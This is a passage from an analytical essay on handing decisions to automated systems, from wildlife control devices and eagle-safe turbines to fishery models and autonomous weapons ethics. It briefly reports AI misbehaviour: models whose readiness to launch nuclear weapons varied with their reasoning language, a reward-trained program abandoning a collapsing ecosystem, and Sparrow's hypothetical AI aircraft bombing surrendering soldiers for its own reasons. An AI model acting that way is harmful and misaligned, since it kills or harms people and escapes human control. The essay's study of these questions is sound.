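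*Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) describes the Felixer's original rule for identifying targets. Four laser sensors, arranged in a diamond, point across the track. An animal counts as a target only if it breaks the two side beams together, at about the same distance, while staying under the top beam. It must also block the bottom beam for no longer than a walking cat's legs would and move at the usual speed of a cat or fox. The newest model uses an AI camera instead.

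The most thorough test ran from March 2021 to August 2023 in the desert dunes of Sturt National Park, New South Wales. Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, put out up to nine units, which recorded 17,425 passing animals and objects. Cats accounted for 1,144 of these, and the units fired at 292, about a quarter. They also fired at one fox, also a legitimate target, and mistakenly at nine kangaroos, a tumbleweed and a bilby (a threatened marsupial). They never fired at people, who passed 273 times.

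Pedler and colleagues report that the device was 99.93 per cent accurate with non-targets. Much of that accuracy comes from easy cases, since the passes included thousands of mice, more than 2,000 vehicles and a great deal of windblown debris. A harder test is the share of shots that were wrong, which was 11 of 304, or 3.6 per cent. This is still far better than poisoned meat. In another study at the same site, foxes and dingoes ate none of the baits meant for them, while birds took 57.5 per cent. The wrong shots probably did little harm, because a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would have to swallow ten cartridges of gel to have a 50 per cent chance of dying.

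The share of cats hit depended heavily on the setting.

| How the unit picks targets | Cat passes fired at | Kangaroo passes fired at |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, conservative setting | 20–23% | 0.41% |
| Lasers, standard setting | 40–43% | 2.25% |
| AI camera | 44% | 0% |

The standard setting roughly doubled the rate for cats and raised the rate for kangaroos more than fivefold, although the kangaroo figures come from only nine shots. The parks service allowed only the conservative setting for the first two years. Whether that was too cautious depends on how many kangaroos it is worth spraying to kill one more cat, which is the same kind of choice as setting Lavender's cut-off score.

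The AI camera made no wrong shots in 601 nights, which is promising, but the record is short. The older models made 11 wrong shots in about 4,700 nights. If the AI camera were no better, it would make an average of 1.4 wrong shots in 601 nights, and there would be about a one in four chance of seeing none.

Other trials on the Australian mainland and nearby islands also found very few shots at non-target animals. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* reports none in 1,024 passes by such animals inside a fenced paddock. Landscape South Australia's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports that six units on Kangaroo Island fired at 13 of 20 cats and at none of more than 1,300 other animals. Pedler and colleagues list earlier studies in which units fired at up to 82 per cent of cats, and attribute the drop since then partly to more cautious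 software. The earlier rates are therefore a poor guide to how current units perform.

Cats that survive a failed attack can become harder to kill, as human enemies can. Six of nine shots at cats wearing satellite collars were fatal. In the main trial area, the researchers knew of 24 occasions on which a cat survived. On 18 of them, staff had loaded too few capsules, so the device made a loud noise and sprayed nothing. One male cat that survived such a misfire lived for at least nine more months, often near other units, but none of them photographed him again.

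It is less certain whether Felixers reduced the number of cats. Over the final year, cameras detected 19 cats per 100 nights where the devices operated and 46 in the park next door. But the researchers compared only one area with Felixers and one without, and fences partly enclosed the area with Felixers. Felixers cost about as much per cat as a professional shooter (A$274 to A$597, compared with A$299 to A$571), though the Felixer figures count every cat fired at as removed. The devices were out of action about 15 to 18 per cent of the time.

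The laser rule worked much less well in Tasmania, where Rickards and colleagues ran units in 2020 and 2021 with the poison switched off. The devices picked out 48 per cent of passing cats as targets, but also 23 per cent of passing Tasmanian devils, an endangered species devastated by a contagious cancer. The poison in one cartridge has an even chance of killing a devil of about 1.9 kilograms, so young animals would have been in most danger. The researchers had been just as worried about quolls, spotted marsupials about the size of a cat, but the devices picked out a quoll in only one of 661 passes. Quolls have shorter legs than cats and run with a different gait.

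Australian guidance now requires a photo-only trial before poison is loaded. Feral Cat and Fox's *Feral cat management tool* tells users not to load poison if more than 0.5 per cent of the off-target animals in the trial are classified as targets. The results for Tasmanian devils would have far exceeded that limit. The guidance says the AI cameras greatly reduce the risk, but the Tasmanian figures predate them, and Rickards and colleagues wanted the new model tested on devils too.

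### Turbines that stop for eagles

IdentiFlight uses cameras on towers to find birds up to a kilometre away, and image recognition to pick out the eagles. At a wind farm in Wyoming, it stopped a turbine when an object it had classified as an eagle with at least 90 per cent confidence came within 150 metres. It also stopped the turbine for an eagle within 350 metres whose speed and course would bring it to the blades in 15 seconds.

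*Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) compared that farm with another about 15 kilometres away that had no such system. Eagle deaths fell by 63 per cent at the first farm and rose by 113 per cent at the second. If deaths at the first farm would otherwise have risen just as steeply, the system cut them by 82 per cent, with a range of 75 to 89 per cent.

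Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, thought this estimate far too precise. The original study compared four years before the change with a single year after it, and ignored how much deaths vary from year to year. It assumed that whatever happened at one farm would have happened at the other. It also left out 7 of 42 reported deaths. Their corrected estimate was a 50 per cent fall, with a range from an 89 per cent fall to a 159 per cent rise. The data therefore could not rule out that deaths had more than doubled.

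The original team replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (2023) that they had excluded the seven eagles because searchers found them outside the search areas or by chance. They also objected that the critics had ignored the second wind farm. They cited their newer analysis, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022), which used more data and compared identical turbines. It estimated that eagle fatalities fell by 85 per cent, with a range of 12 to 100 per cent.

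That figure is based on very few birds. Searchers found 18 dead eagles at the first farm in the four years before the change and two in the 16 months after it. At the second farm they found seven before and four after. Adjusted for missed carcasses, the death rate at the first farm fell by about two thirds, from 4.5 a year to 1.5. The rest of the 85 per cent comes from the apparent doubling at the second farm, which depends on those four carcasses. The team estimated a 97 per cent probability that deaths at the first farm fell relative to the second. They are probably right that the system saved eagles there, but the much wider range supports the critics' complaint about precision.

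False alarms are far easier to count than deaths. In *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (2023), Duerr, Parsons and colleagues tested IdentiFlight, which orders turbines to stop when it detects eagles, at a Californian wind farm for a year from June 2018. They recorded its orders without stopping the turbines. The system correctly identified 77 per cent of the eagle records and 85 per cent of the non-eagle records, but it issued 5,439 orders for things that were not eagles, many of them ravens, and 850 for eagles. False alarms outnumbered correct orders because eagles were rare among the things that flew past, and the same problem arises when software looks for a few fighters in a city.

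Those numbers would be unacceptable in a targeting system, but they are tolerable here, where the average stop would have lasted under four minutes. The stops would have totalled about 355 hours, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the year for the 21 turbines involved, though the cameras only partly covered 13 of them. By the rule from the first section, stopping a turbine is worthwhile if p exceeds C/(B + C). About 14 per cent of the orders were for eagles, so the system is worthwhile if a stop for an eagle is worth at least 6.4 times what a needless stop costs. The case is weaker if only immediate danger counts, because only 13 orders concerned eagles that entered the space swept by the blades. The company that runs the wind farm paid for the study, and the software has changed since.

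The most recent figures come from the Cattle Hill wind farm in Tasmania. In 2025 its operator said that no eagle had died there for more than a year and a half, following an upgrade to IdentiFlight, and that stopping turbines reduced output by less than 1 per cent. RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths* later added a correction. According to the farm's own compliance report, published that November, a turbine had killed a wedge-tailed eagle in October 2024, about nine months before the operator's announcement. One death does not mean that the system failed, but the operator's claim was wrong.

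### Sending rangers after snares

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, is a decision-support system. It divides a park into squares a kilometre wide and uses the terrain, roads, villages and past patrols to estimate where rangers are most likely to find poaching. It then plans routes that should lead rangers to as many snares as possible, given that each patrol has to return to its post.

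*AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an early test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Rangers went to two seldom-patrolled areas that PAWS had marked as hotspots and found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91 per cent of past months. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), Xu, Gholami and colleagues call that test inconclusive because it had no comparison group. In their own tests, in Uganda's Murchison Falls park and Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, they sent rangers to areas of high, medium and low predicted risk without telling them which was which.

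| Park and predicted risk | Squares patrolled | Squares with poaching | Finds per 100 km patrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, high | 54 | 23 (43%) | 8.6 |
| Murchison Falls, medium | 55 | 12 (22%) | 10.4 |
| Murchison Falls, low | 23 | 3 (13%) | 5.2 |
| Srepok, high | 42 | 14 (33%) | 13.5 |
| Srepok, medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 4.5 |
| Srepok, low | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The Murchison Falls figures combine two rounds, from November 2017 to March 2018, and the Srepok figures cover December 2018 and January 2019. Xu and colleagues compare the shares of squares, which favour the software in both parks. But rangers in Murchison Falls covered about five kilometres in each high-risk square and only about two in each of the others, and rangers find more when they search for longer. Per kilometre, they found slightly more in medium-risk squares than in high-risk squares. The Srepok result is more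 convincing because the rangers spread their effort fairly evenly. A second round there in February and March 2019 gave much the same pattern.

In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the usual 200 or 300. This may have saved many animals, but comparing one month with past months has the same weakness that Xu and colleagues criticised in the early Ugandan test.

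PAWS learns from patrol records, which contain only the poaching that patrols detected (*Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching*, 2018). Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and Beale measured how much patrols miss (*Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability*, 2020). Local guides, all former hunters, set 886 harmless snares in a Cambodian forest, and teams then searched plots 500 metres square. An hour's search had about a 20 per cent chance of finding any given snare.

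An empty record is therefore weak evidence that a plot has no snares. Suppose 30 per cent of plots contain a single snare. If a patrol searches a plot for an hour and finds nothing, the chance that it contains one drops only to about 26 per cent. If the software treated that plot as safe, it would send fewer patrols, they would find fewer snares, and the records would seem to confirm the prediction.

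Xu and colleagues deal with part of this problem by training several models that each ignore empty records from squares where patrols covered less than a certain distance. They also tested PAWS in places that rangers had seldom visited. But their route planner can be set to avoid squares where the predictions are uncertain, which could keep rangers away from the places with the least data. They report that this setting raises detection by 30 per cent on average, but they calculated that figure from the model's own predictions, not from patrols on the ground. A park could guard against neglecting places with little data by sending, say, a tenth of its patrols to squares picked at random.

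Finding snares also does not necessarily reduce poaching, because patrols can push poachers into neighbouring squares, as Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative AI Against Poaching*. Their newer model accounts for this and for undetected snares. It predicted past poaching in two Ugandan parks 7 to 10 per cent better than the best alternative, on a score that reflects both missed poaching and false alarms. They had yet to run field pilots, so the patrols of 2017 to 2019 remain the stronger evidence.

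### When delegation worked

Felixer in the desert and IdentiFlight are the clearest successes, and both had narrow tasks. A Felixer only has to separate cats and foxes from whatever else uses one track, and IdentiFlight only has to find eagles near a turbine. By contrast, the self-running marsh that Cantrell and colleagues imagined would involve hundreds of species and no fixed list of jobs.

Mistakes also had minor consequences. A turbine can start again within minutes, and a red kangaroo can survive a dose of gel. But the consequences depend on the place as much as on the machine, since the same laser-equipped devices that did little harm at Sturt could have poisoned young devils in Tasmania. A device's safety record at one site should not be enough to approve its use at another.

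Staff could quickly see what the machines got wrong. A Felixer photographs the animals it ignores as well as those it sprays, so people can count both kinds of error, which an officer with a target list cannot do. The manufacturer used these data to upgrade the software 11 times during the Sturt trial. Feedback on whether the machines achieved their goal was much slower. Learning anything about eagle deaths took years of carcass searches, and PAWS gets almost no feedback from places where rangers don't go.

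People also largely agreed on the aim, since hardly anyone wants eagles to hit turbines. Stopping the turbines reduced output by 1 per cent, which left little to argue about. Agreement is weaker for PAWS, because some of the people who set snares are villagers hunting for meat. The software can still help rangers find the snares, but this helps one side of a dispute without settling it.

### A Felixer for dingoes

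Dingoes are a harder case because people disagree about whether to kill them. Sheep farmers poison them to protect their flocks, while many Aboriginal people value them, and some ecologists want to keep them because they hunt kangaroos and feral cats. Felixers photographed 52 passing dingoes at Sturt and fired at none. Suppose a manufacturer retrained the AI camera so that Felixers fired at dingoes.

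If the dingo were added to the list of targets, the task would be as narrow as before and the photographs would arrive just as fast. Each of those 52 passes would count as a missed opportunity instead of a correct decision, although the animals and the sensors had not changed. The device might well be very accurate, but that would no longer reassure the people who object, because a perfect device would kill exactly the animals they want to keep. The killings also could not be undone if people later changed their minds.

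A rehearsal without poison would still show everyone how many dingoes the device would kill and where. The two sides might then agree to protect some areas, or to limit deaths per year and have the device switch itself off at the limit. If they could not agree, a farmer might install one anyway, saying it affected only his own land. But dingoes roam widely, so it would also kill animals his neighbours wanted alive.

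## Value judgements that data cannot settle

The farmer and his neighbours could agree on how many dingoes a device would kill and still disagree about whether to install it. Critics of delegation think such disagreements are common in decisions about war and nature. Some argue that people cannot write down their aims fully enough for a machine to follow. Others argue that even a machine with the right aims would apply them without judgement, which they find unacceptable when it kills people. Better engineering might answer the first objection but would do little to answer the second.

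### Writing morality down

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised both objections against autonomous weapons. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post about their paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, summarises the objection about writing down aims. According to this argument, a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify that judgement as a complete list of principles. People cannot do this, so no machine can exercise moral judgement.

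Some philosophers argue that people cannot codify morality. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle the code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically "would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. For example, a rule against shooting people who raise their hands can give the wrong answer when a soldier meets a man with his hands up whose comrade is reaching for a detonator. A programmer can add an exception for that case, but will then need another for when the comrade is reaching for a bandage instead.

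The claim about machines is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions replied that a program could infer its own principles from many examples, so nobody would have to list them. Current language models support this reply, since they can read about a situation that nobody anticipated and give a sensible account of what matters in it. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that was both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements.

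Software that learns from examples still depends on the values of whoever labels them. Suppose an army trains a program on 10,000 past strikes that its lawyers have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and a second army trains another on the same strikes, but its stricter lawyers mark 1,500 of them differently. Each program might learn to imitate its own lawyers almost perfectly, and the two would then disagree about roughly 15% of strikes. Adding more strikes to the data would not show which lawyers were right. Learned judgement can also be erratic, as in the models whose tendency to launch nuclear weapons changed with the language they reasoned in.

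A set of rules also doesn't have to be complete if somebody can deal with the exceptions. The tuna commission's scientists can declare that conditions have moved outside the range they tested, and they have months to decide what to do. An automated weapon has only seconds to detect an exception and respond to it.

### Weighing lives against a military gain

Proportionality is the hardest rule of war to write down. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in the houses beside a bridge, and perhaps how long destroying the bridge would delay an enemy column. But deaths and hours of delay have no common unit, and converting both into lives does not solve the problem. If the delay would save 12 of the army's own soldiers and the bombing would kill eight civilians, the commander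 still has to decide how to weigh the soldiers' lives against those of civilians on the other side.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, doubts that an algorithm written in advance could make this comparison (*Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, 2017). He points out that lawyers interpret the rule through ideas such as common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do. The value of a target also keeps changing, as when the bridge becomes much less important once the column has crossed it.

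People disagree about how to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were unlikely to give the two the same relative values, and that commanders from different countries would sometimes disagree in close cases. In those cases, there is therefore no single human answer for a machine to match. But an officer who gets a close case wrong can at least explain how he weighed it, and other people can tell him why they disagree.

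US Air Force officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) propose in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* that machines list the options, work out the possible results and estimate how likely each is. Commanders would assign each result a value in points, and could do so beforehand if the machine had to act quickly.

In one example, a commander gives 1,000 points for destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and subtracts 500 for losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier and losing no jets then scores 1,000, the same as sinking two carriers and losing two jets. If she strongly prefers one of these results, the points do not reflect her real values and she should change the points. This test is useful, and probably few commanders have ever applied it to their own priorities.

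The short list of points in the same example treats the loss of a tenth jet as no worse than the loss of the first, even if the commander has only ten. She could set different points for each stage of a battle, but the more situations she covers, the closer she comes to McDowell's endless code. The example also leaves out civilians. If she took off 50 points for each civilian death, she would be declaring that a carrier was worth up to 20 civilian lives. DeWees and colleagues accept that such figures put a value on life. They think commanders already do this whenever they order an attack and should do it openly.

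### Limits on civilian deaths

Some armies have already set numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved them all. In Gaza, according to the intelligence officers who described Lavender to Yuval Abraham, the army at first accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Israel's army says it weighs the expected harm against the military advantage separately for each target.

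Under the American limit, a strike expected to cause more than 30 deaths went to a more senior person for consideration, and below 30 the commander still had a legal duty to judge whether the harm was excessive. Under the Israeli limit, as the officers described it, nobody had to judge whether killing a particular militant justified the civilian deaths if fewer than 20 were expected. A numerical limit can therefore require someone to exercise judgement or excuse everyone from doing so, depending on the rules that apply above and below it.

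One way to tell whether the moral judgement lies in the limit or in the software is to imagine a clerk doing the software's job. The clerk counts the people living in a building, compares the total with a limit of 20, and approves or rejects the strike. If the results would be much the same, whoever chose the limit made the moral judgement, once for thousands of strikes. The software's estimate of how many people are inside still matters, because if it counts 15 people in a building that holds 40, the strike is approved despite the limit.

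A limit is also a poor substitute for the rule of proportionality. It applies to each strike, not to the total, so with a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike, an army could attack 100 junior militants and kill 2,000 civilians. The army could also split an attack expected to kill 36 people into two that would kill 18 each. The law is harder to evade in this way because, as Heyns notes, it applies to an attack as a whole. Even so, a low, strictly enforced limit would protect many civilians, whether a person or a machine applied it.

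### Fish now or fish later

Decisions about fisheries can depend heavily on the discount rate, a number few people notice, which sets how much less future profit counts than profit today. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a high enough discount rate can make wiping out a species the most profitable choice.

Suppose a stock of x tonnes of fish grows by rx(1 − x/K) tonnes each year, where r is the growth rate per tonne when fish are scarce and K is the carrying capacity. Total growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or when the sea is crowded, and fastest when the stock is K/2. Suppose also that the price of fish never changes and that catching them costs nothing.

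An owner who wants the greatest value from all future catches has to compare two uses of a tonne of fish. Left in the sea, it raises the stock's yearly growth by r(1 − 2x/K). Sold, it brings in money that earns interest at the discount rate, d. It pays to keep fishing the stock down until these returns are equal, which happens when

x = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

The table shows the result for a stock with a growth rate of 10 per cent.

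| Discount rate | Stock left in the sea | Yearly catch it can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50K | 2.5% of K |
| 3% | 0.35K | 2.3% of K |
| 5% | 0.25K | 1.9% of K |
| 8% | 0.10K | 0.9% of K |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

If the discount rate is at least as high as the fish population's growth rate, leaving fish in the sea never earns as much as selling them and banking the money, so the plan that maximises value is to catch them all. Real fleets would usually stop sooner, because the last fish are expensive to find. This cost protects a species less if it gathers in dense shoals, or if each fish sells for as much as a bluefin tuna.

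Scientists can measure r and K, and the answer depends heavily on how well they do it. If the true growth rate were 6 per cent, the best stock at a 3 per cent discount rate would be 0.25K and not 0.35K. (Slow-breeding animals do badly under this formula.)

Surveys of fish cannot determine the discount rate, d. An economist might take it from market interest rates, which are observable, but those rates reflect how people alive now trade their own money between years, and people who will want to fish in 2126 have no part in that market. At 3 per cent, a tonne caught a century from now counts the same as about 52 kilograms caught today. Two governments could accept every fact about the fish and still disagree about whether that is fair.

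The quota policy that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained depends on the same choice of discount rate, because its reward is the discounted catch. The best policy in their test problem leaves a fish stock of 0.5, which is what the formula gives with no discounting if the carrying capacity is 1. With a high enough discount rate, the same kind of training should produce a program that scores highly while catching all the fish. The researchers recognise this danger and ask what would happen if people chose an objective that unexpectedly caused damage.

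Their second experiment shows how the choice of reward can settle value judgements without anyone discussing them. They trained a program to look after an imaginary ecosystem close to a tipping point, past which it would collapse and be very hard to restore. The reward was the benefit from the ecosystem minus the cost of protecting it, and doubling the effort in any year quadrupled the cost. The program spent heavily at first. It prevented far more collapses than a simple policy of holding conditions steady, but took about 200 simulated years to earn more reward than that policy. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a benefit 200 years away counts for less than 0.3 per cent of its full value, so a government that discounted at that rate might well refuse to fund the heavy early spending.

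When the ecosystem had almost disappeared, the program stopped spending altogether, which happened in 3 of 100 runs. Stopping was the sensible choice under the reward its designers set, since a ruined ecosystem was worth little and a rescue was expensive. A person who believes that people have a duty to repair a lake they have damaged would still call it a moral failure.

The choice of reward can also determine which facts are worth knowing. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) developed fishing rules for simulated walleye, a freshwater fish popular with anglers in Alberta, under three goals.

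- One goal was the total weight of the catch.
- Another favoured steady catches by raising each year's catch to the power 0.6. Ten yearly catches of 10 then score about 40, while a single catch of 100 scores about 16.
- The last counted only large, old fish, which anglers want as trophies.

Telling the program the average weight of the fish, as well as the size of the stock, helped with the trophy goal but not with the other two. A manager therefore has to choose a goal before knowing which data are relevant. The researchers picked these goals themselves to illustrate familiar trade-offs, and they note that setting goals for a real fishery usually involves the people the fishery affects.

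### Values inside working models

Public agencies already rely on models that contain value judgements like these. *How Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making Is Influencing Environmental Law and Climate Adaptation* (Ziaja, 2022) examines two of them in California. Both are decision-support systems, so people can reject their recommendations.

INFORM helps officials decide when to release water from reservoirs along the Sacramento River. Farms, cities, fish and hydroelectric plants all need the water, and the reservoirs also have to keep space free for floodwater. The model gives each purpose a numerical weight, with the highest for flood control and the lowest for hydropower, and searches for the best overall plan. An official chooses how far ahead the model should plan and then sees the trade-offs.

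Studies over several years found that INFORM did better than ordinary reservoir management on every purpose measured, including water for farms, water for cities, river flow and electricity. This is an important point in favour of such models, because nobody needs to decide whether fish matter more than farms if a plan gives everybody more than they had before. The old rules left plenty of room for improvement, since engineers had written most of them for single dams in the mid-twentieth century, using weather records that no longer match the climate. The weights given to each purpose start to matter once the model can find no further improvements that benefit everyone, which may happen quickly in a severe drought.

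Some of the choices built into INFORM have been forgotten. While developing it, the researchers asked reservoir operators how they worked. The operators sometimes felt free to depart slightly from the written rules, and the researchers built these departures into the model. Nobody Ziaja later interviewed could remember what they were. Officials may therefore be following informal exceptions to the law that nobody can now list.

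The other model, RESOLVE, helps California's utilities regulator plan which power plants to build. It divides the state into eleven zones and represents a year as 37 separate days, so planners can compare many scenarios quickly. The public can inspect the model, but it treats future prices and regulations as known when they are not. Ziaja sees little harm in these simplifications unless people treat the results as instructions.

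The clearest case of a hidden choice involves a different model, used by a power company in the Pacific Northwest. A member of the regulator's staff told Ziaja that the company regularly cited the model as proof that it could not close its old coal plants without risking blackouts. But the company had set the model to include those plants in every scenario. When it changed the setting, the results showed that it could close some of them safely. The company had presented its own decision as a prediction, and anyone who saw only the output would have had no reason to object.

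### A thermostat for the planet

Some scientists study whether aircraft could cool the Earth by releasing sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Nobody knows exactly how much cooling a given amount would produce. A feedback controller avoids the problem by adjusting the amount each year, much as a thermostat adjusts a boiler.

In a simple controller, the amount released next year is a × e + b × E, where e is the gap between the actual temperature and the target, and E is the sum of all the gaps so far. The first term responds to a hot year, while the second keeps raising the amount for as long as the temperature stays above the target. Engineers choose a and b so that the system responds quickly enough without swinging between too warm and too cold.

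Ben Kravitz, Douglas MacMartin and colleagues tested a more elaborate controller in a climate model in 2017. It adjusted releases at four latitudes every year from 2020 to 2099, while greenhouse gases in the model rose steeply. It kept three temperature measures close to their 2020 levels: the global average, the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. Governments using such a system would not have to agree beforehand on how sensitive the climate is, just as they do not have to agree on the size of the stock when they use the tuna formula.

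Countries would have to agree on the controller's target. The researchers used 2020 as a convenient reference, but the controller would work the same way with the 1950 temperature or one a degree warmer than today's. An island state losing land to the sea might want a cooler planet, while a country whose northern ports freeze every winter might want a warmer one. Countries would also have to agree on what to measure, because a controller that tracks only temperatures could meet all its targets in a year when the monsoon failed.

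### Stating values in the open

Supporters of delegation can answer much of this by pointing out that officers and ministers already make the same trade-offs, usually without disclosing them. A written number is easier to challenge. If a fisheries minister allows a large catch because of an election, the public may never find out how little weight the minister gave to future catches. If the ministry publishes a discount rate of 8 per cent, a journalist can work out that this means fishing the stock down to a tenth of its natural size.

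The reply works best for the tuna and whale formulas, because governments chose the tuning themselves and can change it. A commission can set a new target at a later meeting, usually before the old one does much harm, whereas nobody can revise a weapon's values after it has struck.

It works much less well when people cannot see the number. INFORM's forgotten exceptions came from operators' private habits and are no more open to debate than those habits were. Armies also have a real reason to keep their limits on civilian deaths secret. If an army announced that it would accept 20 civilian deaths for each militant killed, its enemy could keep 21 civilians near every militant. A parliamentary committee could examine the limit in private, which would be better than nothing, but the people living near the targets would still have no say.

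A debate about a model's weights also covers only the values that somebody thought to include. INFORM does not include the effect of water releases on the river's temperature, which threatened fish depend on. People arguing about the weights for farms and hydropower might never discuss temperature, because the model has no weight for it.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would object to autonomous weapons even if an army wrote down exactly the right aims and its weapons followed them, because the weapons would not be acting for the right reasons. Just-war theory has long been concerned with soldiers' motives as well as their actions. A soldier should kill an enemy because the enemy is a legitimate threat, not out of hatred or for pleasure. On most philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which may in turn require consciousness.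 If machines have none of these, they cannot kill for the right reasons, however accurate they are.

The philosophers compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule but is indifferent to the moral reasons behind them. Many people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if they made no mistakes. But part of that unease may come from doubt that the soldiers would keep obeying the rules, and stipulating that they would may not remove that doubt.

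Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later conceded that the argument "cuts both ways". A machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either, so it will never kill from cruelty or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) builds on this to argue that such machines would be morally preferable to real soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Only an army of ideal soldiers would be better in this respect.

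The objection must also be weighed against the number of people killed. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine with none does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier because he can act for the right reasons would mean 15 more wrongful attacks. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that the lack of right reasons always counts against using the machine, but that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh it. The objection therefore does not rule out a weapon that is clearly safer for civilians, though they do not say how large the advantage must be.

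### Respect for the person killed

Heyns thinks that accuracy could never be enough to justify a weapon that acts without human deliberation. In his view, people have a right to dignity as well as a right to life, and a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill keeps the right to dignity. Such a weapon, he argues, treats its target as an object to remove and destroys the target's hope, however faint, that somebody on the other side will show mercy.

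He compares autonomous weapons with the mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die. Many lawyers think this violates the right to life, because it prevents the judge from considering the particular person. A programmer who decides in advance whom a weapon should kill is in a similar position to the legislature.

The comparison is powerful, but if killing without individual consideration violates dignity, so does much of ordinary warfare. Heyns himself explains that the law of war allows commanders to attack enemy soldiers because they belong to the enemy's forces, without considering them as individuals or waiting until they pose an immediate threat. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the people in it. Sharkey (2018), who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts that other weapons also compromise dignity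 and advises critics not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

Skerker and colleagues try to explain why being attacked by a machine would be different from being attacked by a gunner. They suggest that soldiers on both sides enter a kind of contract, in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other people who can understand what a life is worth. An army that sends a machine to kill breaks this contract. The idea explains why a soldier might resent being hunted by a robot more than being shelled by a person. But it applies most naturally to volunteers, and Skerker and colleagues leave aside the harder case of conscripts. It also offers little to civilians, who never agreed to be attacked by anyone and whose main interest is in not being hit.

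Others doubt that human judgement is always more respectful. The philosopher MacIntosh argues that people bring their biases to the law, while robots could apply it without bias. A soldier who shoots a man because of his ethnic group has not considered him as an individual. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, also defend the use of such weapons, drawing on just-war theory and not only on a count of the lives saved. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Dignity*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University, argues that people who hand such decisions to machines damage their own dignity, because they give up the responsibility to think about those decisions. On that view, an army could wrong its own citizens by using such a weapon, even if it never hit a civilian.

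The most practical reply is that people, too, often follow rules without exercising judgement. An officer who approves a strike because the estimate is 19 and the limit is 20 has weighed nothing, so replacing that officer with software would remove very little respect. Heyns asks for somebody to consider whether the particular attack is necessary, not for human thought before every shot, so his argument gives no reason to keep an approval that involves no deliberation.

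But a person who usually follows rules can still refuse to. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler caught up with a badly damaged American bomber. He could lawfully have shot it down and qualified for a high decoration, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the story to show that human soldiers provide a second barrier after the law, because they may decide not to kill even when the law allows it.

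A weapon programmed to spare crippled aircraft would do so far more reliably than pilots did in 1943, and might save more lives than occasional mercy does. But it would spare only the kinds of people its designers had thought of, and enemies could exploit the rule by pretending to be crippled. Nobody knows how often soldiers show mercy that no rule requires, or how often they kill when the rules forbid it, so nobody can say whether such weapons would leave civilians and defeated soldiers better or worse off overall. Stigler could show mercy partly because he flew close enough to see the damage to the bomber and its wounded crew, and an officer who sees only a name and a score does not have that kind of information.

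## Who answers for the decision, and what human control the law requires

In *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have thrown down their weapons and are trying to surrender. No human ordered the attack, and the aircraft did not malfunction. It bombed the soldiers for a reason, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners. Killing soldiers who are surrendering is a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom a court could put on trial.

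He concluded that nobody could fairly be tried. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine has caused harm and blaming any person for it would be unfair.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow starts from the claim that an army in any war fights justly only if someone can fairly take responsibility for each death it causes. He sees this as the least that soldiers owe the people they kill. He then considers everyone who might answer for the attack on the surrendering column.

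If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. An autonomous machine also learns from experience, so its makers cannot foresee everything it will do. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

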